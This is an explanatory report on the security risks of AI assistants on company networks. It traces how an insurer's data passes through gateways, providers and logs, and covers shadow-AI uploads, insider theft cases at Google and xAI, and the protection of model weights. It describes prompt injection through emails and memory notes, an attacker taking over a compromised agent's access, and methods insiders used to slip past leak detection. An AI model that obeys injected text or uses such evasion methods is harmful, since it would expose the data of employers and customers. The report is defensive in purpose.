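# Security Risks of AI Systems on Connected Networks: Insider Threats, Model Exploitation and Data Breaches

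## What a deployed AI system holds, and who can reach it

The security risks of an AI system on a connected network are that confidential data can leave the system and that someone without authority can make it act. Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that continues any text it receives using patterns learned from a large body of text. Companies now connect these models to email, files and customer records, send requests through outside suppliers, and store the conversations. Each of these practices puts confidential data in a new place, where it can leak through staff, the trained model itself, hostile text that an assistant reads, suppliers, or unsecured storage.

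The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, affect the system or take data out. For an AI system, those points include every document the model reads, since a document can carry unauthorised instructions.

An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee, contractor or supplier's worker, who leaks or misuses data by accident or on purpose. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the word more broadly for anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or inside knowledge, including a repair person with a badge. Some security officers would also include AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as reading mail or running code. CISA's updated guide does not cover them, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide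 Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). A practical reason to keep the word for people is that somebody gave the agent its access, and that person or department can answer for it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. *What is personal data?*, published by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, gives names, addresses and health records as examples. A claim file without a name can still qualify if the date, the street and the injury together point to one person.

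### The parts of the system

A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 staff, and its claims handlers use an assistant that reads their mail and the claim files. The insurer took a general model built by others and trained it further on past claims so that its drafts would follow the company's practice. It pays an outside company, called an inference provider, to run the model on the provider's machines and answer the insurer's requests.

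Training data is the text from which a developer sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. The insurer never handles the general model's original training data, but it does supply the data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised collection. Here that collection is several years of claims with names, injuries and payments. After fine-tuning, the claims exist in the claims database, in the training file that the engineers prepared and uploaded, and in part in the weights, because of memorisation, in which a model stores particular training examples in a form that others can recover. The training file is easy to forget, but OpenAI, for example, keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them.

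The prompt is the text that the model receives for one request. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. In the insurer's assistant, the user's question may be the smallest part of the prompt, because software adds standing instructions, passages from the claim file, recent mail and the conversation so far. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software usually resends the conversation each time, including any medical report pasted into an earlier message.

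The insurer's claim files are too large for any context window, so the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents from a store and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A retrieval store typically holds copies of the documents, split into passages and indexed by meaning. If an administrator later restricts access to the original file, the copy remains as accessible as before unless the software checks permissions at every search or someone updates the store.

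Memory consists of notes that the assistant saves for later conversations. Where these notes are stored depends on the product. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a memory tool that writes to storage the customer controls, while other services keep such records on the supplier's machines. Logs are records of requests and answers that various parties keep for billing, debugging, audit and detecting misuse.

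Finally, the assistant has tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "open a claim", and credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let its software use those tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government agencies from five countries, warns that attackers can steal credentials when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Anyone who has the credentials for the claims system can use it directly, without going through the model.

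### One request, from the screen and back

Suppose a handler opens the claim of a man with a back injury and asks the assistant to summarise it and draft a reply to the man's solicitor. At this point the request is on the handler's computer, where the handler and anyone who controls that computer can read it.

The request goes first to the assistant's own software, often called an orchestrator, which collects what the model will need, such as the solicitor's last email, the medical report and the notes of two telephone calls. How much it may collect depends on whose permissions it uses. Microsoft designed its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show users only material they may already view. An insurer could instead give its assistant its own account with access to every claim. This is simpler to build, but preventing a handler from seeing all the files would then depend entirely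 on the quality of the software.

Part of a user's prompt may leave the protected service when an AI assistant searches the web. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes how this happens in Copilot Chat, a version of the assistant that cannot fetch company files by itself. If web search is on, the software takes a few words from the prompt and sends them to the Bing search engine, without the user's name or the employer's identity. Bing operates outside the protected boundary of the office service and under different terms. In Microsoft's example, a user writes that the company is considering acquiring a firm called Fabrikam, and the software searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Bing therefore receives the target's name, though not the word "acquisition".

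The insurer sends its AI traffic through a gateway, a relay that tracks costs, enforces limits and can check for sensitive content. The gateway's settings determine whether it keeps the medical report. Cloudflare's *Logging* describes a gateway whose log entries can include both prompt and response. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* describes one that leaves the content out by default, but an administrator can turn on storage from a settings page, with immediate effect. LiteLLM then masks strings that look like known credentials, such as a pasted password, but not the contents of a medical report. The insurer's platform engineers can typically read whatever the gateway stores, and if a supplier hosts the gateway, some of the supplier's staff may be able to as well.

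Next the prompt reaches the inference provider. OpenAI does not train its models on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. One of its main interfaces also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off, and stored conversations and document stores remain until someone deletes them. According to an OpenAI page captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, access is limited to authorised employees with particular duties, such as investigating abuse, and to specialised contractors.

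A large customer can often negotiate zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store the customer's prompts and the model's answers. The promise has exceptions, which the insurer's lawyers would do well to identify before its developers run into them. Anthropic excludes several features, including file storage and batch processing. A request that uses an excluded feature generally goes through without an error, so a developer can take data outside the agreement without noticing. Anthropic may also keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. If the insurer rents the same model through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon processes the data, and the insurer has to check Amazon's terms instead.

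The most capable models come with stricter conditions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires conversations with them to be stored for 30 days, on the ground that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, except that the company keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular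 models, with written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic now has a comparable scheme that places the safety records in the customer's own storage. Under either scheme, the insurer still has to guard a record of the conversation.

If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator receives whatever the call contains and keeps it under its own policy.

In Copilot Chat, Microsoft logs both the prompt and the response in the employer's part of Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, before the user sees the reply. From then on, the employer's side holds the fullest record of the conversation. Microsoft's tools let administrators search prompts and answers by keyword, see which files an interaction touched, and keep copies of conversations that users have deleted. With certain retention settings, the system also keeps the cited version of a source document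 after someone deletes the original. The handler at the insurer may therefore clear the chat and believe the medical report is gone when the compliance department can still retrieve it.

The table below shows who can reach what at the insurer, assuming permissions work as intended. The outsider who supplies text is anyone whose words end up in the prompt, such as a claimant, a solicitor or the owner of a web page. They can attempt prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions.

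| Where the data sits | Employee | Supplier's staff | Outsider who supplies text | Outsider who breaks in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning file of past claims | The engineers who prepared it | Authorised provider staff, until the insurer deletes the file | No direct route | The whole file, from the insurer's storage or the provider's |
| Model weights | Any user, indirectly, through the model's answers | Engineers who run the model | Indirectly, if the assistant sends its answers out | The weights file, or unlimited questions under a stolen login |
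| Prompt and context window | The user who made the request | Reviewers, where the contract allows it | Can add instructions, and may get the contents sent out | Live requests, from a captured gateway or orchestrator |
| Retrieval store | Documents within the user's permissions | The host's administrators, if a supplier hosts it | Through the assistant, as far as its access extends | The whole store |
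| Memory | The user, and some administrators | The host's administrators, if a supplier hosts it | May plant a false note or draw a real one out | Every user's notes |
| Insurer's and gateway's logs | Administrators and investigators | Gateway staff, if a supplier hosts it | No direct route | Conversations of many employees at once |
| Provider's logs | Seldom anyone | A restricted group of staff and contractors | No direct route | Conversations of many customers at once |
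| Tools and credentials | Use of the tools; a few administrators hold the keys | Each tool's operator sees what it receives | May trigger a tool through the assistant | Everything the key opens |

### What is new, and what is not

The column for outsiders who supply text would be nearly empty for a well-built ordinary program. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difference by comparing language models with databases. Attackers could once type a database command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers solved this with queries that send the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database engine can never treat the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because its input is a single sequence of tokens and it predicts the next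 one from all of them, whoever wrote them. At the insurer, the solicitor's email and the handler's request reach the model as parts of the same text. Developers can mark outside text as data and train the model to give their own instructions priority, which makes an attack harder but doesn't create a boundary. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever completely fix this weakness.

A second difference is that data is harder to erase from a model's weights than from a database. If a former customer asks the insurer to erase a claim, an administrator can find the entry in the claims database, delete it and check that it is gone. The fine-tuned model has no such entry, because training on the claim changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, and other claims changed the same weights. Engineers can prompt the model about the customer, but getting nothing back proves little, since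 a differently worded prompt might succeed. The dependable remedy is to fine-tune the general model again without the claim, which takes far less computing than training a model from the start but much more work than deleting a row.

The assistant also combines access that used to be separate. A thief who wanted the insurer's mail, claim files and payment system once needed a way into each. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges acts for someone who lacks them.

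An assistant limited to its user's own permissions avoids the worst of this, but it can still turn up files the user was never meant to see. In a company of 10,000 people, many files are open to more staff than anyone intended, and they were protected because few people knew where to look. An assistant that searches everything its user can open removes that protection. Microsoft offers a setting that hides chosen sites from Copilot and company-wide search without changing users' permissions. This makes the files harder to find, but anyone with access who knows the address can still open them.

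Much of the remaining risk is familiar from other IT systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe AI systems as IT systems and recommend managing their risks within an organisation's existing security programme. A retrieval store open to the internet without a password is exposed like any other unprotected database, and a stolen password lets a thief into the handler's mailbox whether or not an assistant is attached to it. The usual protections apply, above all least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The insurer's fine-tuning file should be encrypted, restricted to a short list of people and given a deletion date, just as a spreadsheet of the same claims would be.

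## Employees who put company data into AI tools

Encryption and a short access list protect the insurer's claims only while the claims stay in systems the insurer controls. An employee with legitimate access can copy a claim into a public chatbot in seconds, usually to finish work sooner. Using AI tools for work without the employer's approval or oversight is called *shadow AI*. A thief can upload data the same way, but the employee wants a summary or working code, and this difference in motive affects which defences help.

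### From a task to a leak

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer has to summarise forty pages of medical reports by the end of the afternoon, and the approved assistant rejects the file as too large. The handler uploads the reports to a public chatbot through a personal account. The chatbot returns a summary and saves the conversation in the handler's history. The insurer's contract with its own AI provider does not cover this, because the account belongs to the handler. The consumer terms, and settings the handler may never have checked, determine how long the chatbot's provider keeps the reports, which of its staff may open them and whether it may train on them.

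The saved copy remains in the account after the employee moves to another employer, and anyone who steals the employee's password can read it. Providers also lose control of their copies, which can expose the files whether or not a model has memorised them. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one such leak, which included business documents. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its own AI agents had accidentally published users' images online in 53 cases (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online*, 2026). The images came from users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and had gone through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners. OpenAI said that the links were not publicly accessible and that most of the images had since been taken down.

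Hartholt (2026) writes in *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* that Dutch civil servants who use ChatGPT or Copilot to prepare policy may also have their conversations released under freedom-of-information law. Deleting the chats can have legal consequences.

Employees can also leak company data without pasting or uploading it. An AI browser extension often collects the pages its user visits, including internal ones, as context for its answers. A supplier may also add an AI feature to software that the employer approved years earlier, such as a meeting program that starts sending transcripts to a model. In that case, the employee has broken no rule and may not know that anything has changed. An employer that relies on a list of approved products will miss the change unless someone also reviews the products' features.

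### Whether anyone read it, and whether a model learned it

When an employee puts company data into an AI tool, it takes separate evidence to show that the data left the company, that it reached an unauthorised person, and that it entered a model. People often speak as if all three had happened.

The data leaves the company when the provider receives it, and the employer can confirm this from a traffic log or the employee's chat history. An unauthorised person, such as a thief with the password, reads it only if someone opens the conversation. The best evidence of this is usually in the provider's access records, which the employer cannot inspect. A model learns the data only if the terms permit training, the provider selects the conversation, its filters leave the sensitive part in, and training stores the passage well enough for someone to recover it. Text that appears once in a large training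 set may not be recoverable. A thief can still read a conversation that was never used for training.

In the autumn of 2025, staff at the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI sites, including ChatGPT. Illingworth (2026) reports in *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* that most of the data came from the departments that provide care and support, and that it included documents under the Youth Act, internal reports and CVs. The council discovered the uploads by sampling its outgoing traffic and notified the data protection authority on 23 October 2025, but it could not say how much data staff had uploaded. In June 2026 the broadcaster NOS reported that the uploads included more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The council had requested their deletion but was still waiting for OpenAI's confirmation.

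CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, reportedly uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025, in a case that became public in January 2026. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, and the uploads set off internal alerts and a review by the Department of Homeland Security. In a letter that February, Senator Grassley (2026) asked for a list of the documents, the findings of the review and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them. The alerts are evidence that the documents left the agency, but they don't show whether anyone contacted OpenAI.

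Data protection authorities take a stricter view of the upload itself. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns in *Caution* (2024) that when an employee enters personal data into a chatbot, the company behind it may gain unauthorised access to that data. On this view, a breach can occur even if nobody at the company opens the file. According to Computable, one report to the regulator concerned a telecoms employee who had put a file of customers' addresses into a chatbot.

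Denmark's data protection authority said on 1 December 2026 that it had sharpened its focus on public AI tools after receiving many breach notifications, according to Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026). Danish public employees are reporting a growing number of cases in which someone shared citizens' data with services such as ChatGPT, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). Part of the growth may come from offices becoming more aware of the problem and more willing to report it.

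### Verizon's figures

The broadest measurements of employee use come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. The US telecoms company compiles this annual study from the records of almost a hundred contributors. The report's figures on uploads come from data loss prevention (DLP) software, which looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation and logs or blocks it, rather than from confirmed breaches. The software records an event when an employee's upload matches a rule, such as one that recognises source code. Verizon analysed 858,440 events from 2025 in which the destination was a generative AI tool that the employer did not trust.

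Source code was by far the most common type of data, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documentation appeared in 3.2% of the events. Shadow AI became the third most common non-malicious insider action in the DLP records, and its share quadrupled from the year before.

Verizon also found that the proportion of employees who regularly use AI rose from 15% to 45% in a year. It defines regular use as opening an AI platform on a company device at least once every 15 days. Of the users, 67% reached AI platforms through non-corporate accounts, down from 72% a year earlier. If these percentages apply to regular users, an employer with 10,000 staff, like the insurer, would still have seen the number of people using non-corporate accounts rise from about 1,100 to about 3,000.

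The 45% figure in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) includes authorised use of AI. LayerX, a browser security company that contributes data to Verizon, overstates the finding by describing it as shadow AI tripling to 45% of the workforce. Use of a personal account does not prove a leak either, since the employee may have used it for something unrelated to work, such as planning a holiday.

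A policy violation in the DLP records means that the software matched data bound for an untrusted destination to a rule. The match may be wrong, as when a programmer pastes a code sample from a public website. The upload may also have failed, because some DLP software blocks what it detects. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% increase in employees *attempting* to upload sensitive data, which is a weaker claim than the headline makes. Verizon reserves the word "breach" for confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party, so a DLP event alone does not qualify.

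The number of events is also a poor guide to the number of people involved, because Verizon's contributors have found for years that a small group of employees commits a large share of policy violations. The ranking of data types depends on what the software can recognise. If, as LayerX argues, code rarely triggers older keyword rules, its true share could be even higher. But a newer classifier may spot code more easily than a confidential plan in ordinary prose, which would inflate code's share. Verizon's totals don't show how much each effect contributes.

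The worry about code goes back to 2023, when Samsung engineers pasted proprietary code into ChatGPT in at least three incidents before the company became aware of it. LayerX cites the case as a preview of Verizon's findings. The behaviour is similar, but neither the Samsung incidents nor the DLP events establish that a competitor obtained any code.

### Bans and approved tools

Eindhoven banned public AI sites for its staff on the day it notified the regulator. There is a good case for such a ban, which stops hurried uploads from work computers and spares the employer from studying the terms of hundreds of services. It makes most sense where a single upload could do lasting harm, as with files on children in care. According to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*, the reported uploads came from an official with an exception, while other employees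 could not use ChatGPT. This slightly supports a ban, although the case does not establish that everyone else complied.

The usual objection to a ban is that it drives use out of sight. The Dutch regulator found that employees often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules, as Computable reports. Rules alone therefore fail to stop some people, although breach reports don't show how many others obeyed. LayerX, which sells an alternative to banning, offers weaker evidence. It says that organisations which banned public AI tools in 2023 still appear in Verizon's 45%, but Verizon's data cannot support this claim because it includes no separate figure for employers with bans.

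A technical block is stronger than a rule, but its side effects are hard to observe. If a claims handler whose computer blocks chatbots photographs a medical report and uploads it from a phone, the insurer's logs will show no upload and the ban will appear to work. Verizon's figures, which cover company devices, would miss that upload too. A fair test would follow the same workforce before and after a ban and ask staff anonymously about AI use on their own devices. Neither Verizon nor LayerX reports such a comparison. Without one, the sensible course for most employers is to block unapproved services on work devices and supply an approved tool that can do the job, including processing the forty-page file.

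A company that buys an AI tool also needs to control which accounts employees use. Paterson (2026) argues in *Employees Are Misusing AI tools at Work* that workers do not distinguish between paid and free tools. Paterson runs a security company with an interest in the matter, but the claim is plausible because the personal and business versions of a chatbot can look much alike. In LayerX's own records, 71.6% of access to generative AI tools was through non-corporate accounts. Only 11.7% of access to AI applications was through a corporate account with single sign-on, where the employer's login system controls entry. Without that control, an employee who leaves may still be able to open old conversations.

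Many employers do not have a list of approved AI tools. Only 38% of organisations in IBM's 2026 study require approval from the IT department before anyone deploys AI, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Verizon found that in the average company more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. Extensions to browsers and coding tools go unnoticed in most organisations, according to Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026*. Employers can block any extension they have not reviewed, which is less convenient for staff but does not depend on anyone recognising sensitive text.

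### Checking the prompt before it leaves

Data loss prevention (DLP) software works differently depending on where the employer installs it. On the network, it inspects outgoing traffic, which a browser normally encrypts. A company can decrypt its staff's web traffic and read the prompts, and Eindhoven found its uploads by sampling traffic, so LayerX overstates the limits of network DLP when it says the software cannot inspect what someone types into a browser. LayerX argues more convincingly that network DLP may not detect whether the text is going to a corporate or a personal account.

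Monitoring tools that connect to approved cloud services through their APIs cannot detect the use of a chatbot the company never approved. Monitoring software on an employee's computer can track files and sometimes the clipboard, but according to LayerX it treats the browser as one program and cannot tell an internal wiki from a chatbot in the next tab.

LayerX checks prompts in the browser, where its software can see the site, the account, the text and any attachment before the employee sends the prompt. The software can then record the event, warn the employee, remove sensitive passages or block the prompt. LayerX says this typically reveals two to three times as much shadow AI as conventional DLP. That estimate comes from the company selling the product, but the technical reason for expecting some increase is sound.

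Even a well-placed filter makes mistakes, and when sensitive prompts are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose the insurer's staff send 40,000 prompts a day, of which 200 contain claim data. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 180 correct alarms and about 400 false ones. If each alarm blocks the prompt, staff will soon look for a way around the filter. The insurer would do better to block only clear matches, such as a claim number next to a diagnosis, and show a warning for other flagged prompts.

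Some data will pass any filter. A filter that checks only text will miss a screenshot, and images were the second most common upload in Verizon's records. A claim file without the claimant's name may also get through, even though it can still be personal data, and the filters don't cover what employees send from personal phones. A browser filter also reads whatever employees type, and if it logs the prompts it flags, the insurer has created another store of medical details.

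### Training and contracts

The lawyer Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the Eindhoven leak to ignorance and convenience. Training can correct ignorance, since a handler may not know that a personal account falls outside the insurer's contract, or that removing a name does not make a medical report anonymous. Training does much less about convenience when the approved tool is slow and a deadline is close. In Verizon's breach records, convenience was a motive in 60% of cases where insiders misused their access, with employees who email work to a personal account as a common example. Those cases are not specifically about AI, but the temptation is the same. Since violations are concentrated among a few people, a warning at the moment of upload and a conversation with repeat offenders should achieve more than an annual course for everyone.

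A business contract with an AI provider can forbid training on the customer's data, limit how long the provider keeps it and give the customer a right to have it deleted. If the provider keeps its promises, these terms make it much less likely that a model learns the data, and they shorten the time in which someone could steal the stored copy. They don't cover an employee's personal account, because the employer is not the customer there. The account holder can usually delete a conversation, so LayerX overstates the problem when it says that no deletion right applies once code enters such an account. But the employer has to rely on the employee or on the provider's goodwill to get the data deleted.

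An employer that discovers an upload should not have everything deleted immediately, because the conversation in the employee's account may be the only complete record of the data that left the company. Jungco (2026), in *Public AI App Data Exposure*, advises companies to verify the exposure, preserve evidence and contain the risk. The employee should save a copy of the conversation and a record of the account's training and sharing settings for the investigators, then delete the original and ask the provider to confirm the deletion in writing.

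## Insiders who abuse their access to AI systems

An employee who means to steal confidential files can use the company's own AI assistant to find and collect them. An engineer who works on the AI system can also take the model's weights, its training data or the designs of the machines that run it. Both have valid logins, so controls that keep outsiders out do little to stop them. On-screen warnings won't stop them either, though a warning may keep a hurried claims handler from uploading a medical report.

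### Searching with the company's assistant

A handler at the insurer might want to sell information about well-known claimants. Without an assistant, the handler has to guess names, look each one up and open the files one at a time. At three minutes a file, 200 files take ten hours. With the assistant, the handler can ask which recent claimants are professional footballers and get a table in reply. Because the retrieval store indexes passages by meaning, a medical report that mentions a training ground may turn up even if it never uses the word "footballer".

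An insider can use an AI assistant to learn things that no single file contains. A cancelled lease, a budget line for severance pay and a gap in a manager's diary may each look harmless, but an assistant that reads all three can infer that an office is about to close. Permissions don't protect against this because they apply to one document at a time.

An assistant that inherits its user's permissions usually stores an access list with each passage of text. When the user asks a question, ordinary software rather than the model checks who is asking, removes the passages that person isn't allowed to open and gives the model the rest. This is a sound design because users can sometimes persuade a model to break a rule, but it cannot reveal text it never received.

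The check depends on the access lists, which in old companies often give employees more access than they need. An employee who moves from fraud investigation to motor claims may keep the old access because nobody removes it. A manager may open a folder to the whole company before a meeting, and every file added later is then open to everyone too. Varonis's *2021 Financial Services Data Risk Report* found that the average employee at the firms it examined could open nearly 11 million files. Varonis sells software for managing permissions, and the figure predates workplace assistants, but it gives a sense of how much an assistant might search for one employee.

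Loose permissions let company search engines expose badly protected files long before language models did, and they are also the cause when an AI assistant exposes such files. But an assistant also reads the files and extracts the valuable parts, which a thief using a search engine would have to do alone. An insurer that tolerated loose permissions for years may therefore have to tighten them before it switches an assistant on.

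The danger is greater when the assistant runs under a shared account that can open every claim, because only the assistant's own software then limits what each user can see. The claims system will also log the assistant as the reader of every file it opens, so investigators can identify the trainee only if the assistant's own log records who made each request. It is better for the assistant to pass the user's identity to the claims system with a short-lived credential that carries only that user's rights. If a job needs broad access, such as a nightly fraud report, the insurer can run it under a separate account that no one can reach through chat.

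Nobody can review 11 million files one by one, and managers who receive long lists of permissions tend to approve them all. The insurer would do better to start with its most sensitive material, such as medical reports and payroll, and check who can open it. An administrator can then test the result by creating an account with a new employee's permissions and asking the assistant about salaries, redundancies and passwords. Any real answer points to a file that needs attention.

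Query logging can help show why someone used an AI system to access data. A record that a claims handler opened 200 claim files is ambiguous, because opening claim files is part of the job. A prompt asking for famous claimants is much better evidence of what the person wanted. However, logging deters only people who know about it, and misuse is caught only if someone reviews the logs.

### Linwei Ding and Google

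The best-documented insider cases in AI concern theft of the technology. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the documents he later took were accessible only to staff whose duties related to them. Google used data loss prevention software to monitor and log certain transfers, and it logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges.

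On 21 May 2022, Ding began copying material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him evade immediate detection but did not explain why. One likely reason is that a newly made PDF lacks the original file's name, labels and digital fingerprint, which software for detecting data leaks often checks.

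The uploads continued until 2 May 2023. The first indictment listed more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised the number to more than 1,000 in February 2025. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, a Chinese technology startup had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, but he did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

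Google did catch one transfer, on 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Six days later he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

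Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its staff searched his network history only after this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the oldest of which had been in the logs for 19 months.

According to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which places the download after he signed the statement. Had Google searched his full history on 8 December, it would probably have found the earlier uploads before he made that copy. An employer that confirms one unauthorised transfer should check everything else the person has sent out rather than rely on a signed promise.

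A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

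It is unclear how much harm the theft did. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's ruling, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding in court, but it should not reassure security teams, because he still copied documents out of one of the world's best-equipped technology companies for almost a year, using a note-taking application.

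### xAI and Xuechen Li

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Li had been one of its first 20 or so engineers, helped to train its Grok models, and had access to components across all of the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares, Li copied confidential material from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He resigned three days later, according to the complaint, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

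xAI alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted his browser history and system logs. These are simple countermeasures, and each defeats a particular kind of control. Renaming gets past a filter that looks for known file names, while compression can hide the contents from one that looks for known text. Deleting logs works if the only copy is on the laptop, so an employer should send them to a separate system as they are written. xAI says that Li later admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present.

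The complaint also lists xAI's safeguards, including background checks, security training, encrypted laptops and a confidentiality agreement. Departing employees sign a certificate that they have returned everything. Disk encryption protects the data on a lost laptop, but not once the owner has logged in. The agreement and the certificate give xAI grounds to sue after an employee has taken data.

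Getting the data back proved difficult. On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its material in his possession, according to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). Li also faced a criminal investigation. His lawyer accepted that an order was coming but warned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li may therefore have a constitutional reason not to disclose where the copies are.

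xAI fared worse against the company that had hired him. It brought a separate suit accusing OpenAI of poaching staff and encouraging them to take secrets, and Lin dismissed it in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without leave to amend. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) adds. That ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and left open whether Li had copied the files. An AI developer can hardly rely on suing a rival to recover what a departing engineer carries off.

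### Copying the weights

Ding took documents, whereas a thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product and can run it without paying for its training and without the developer's safeguards or logs. If the developer trained the model on confidential records, as the insurer did, the thief can also try to recover those records for as long as they like.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research institute RAND, set out 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security to match attackers of increasing ability. It recommended that developers keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems and cut the number of people who can reach them. Some of this has become practice. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to the weights of its most capable model required authorisation by two people, and that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that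 hold them. However, its security standard for that model excluded insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights, although they are the people best placed to steal them.

Model weights are easier to guard than documents in one respect, their size. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, a thief can copy a 200-gigabyte file in about 27 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, the same copy takes about 18 and a half days.

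The cap need not interfere with ordinary use. A 400-word answer is about 2.5 kilobytes of text, so a link of 1 megabit per second can carry about 50 of them per second. A busy public service needs a higher cap, which gives defenders less time.

A cap slows the copying but doesn't prevent it, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices. Ding's uploads were spread over 346 days, long enough for a thief to move the 200-gigabyte file through the capped connection 18 times. A thief can also shrink the file to 50 gigabytes by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality, which cuts the copying time to less than five days. The cap also has to cover every way of taking data out, including portable drives.

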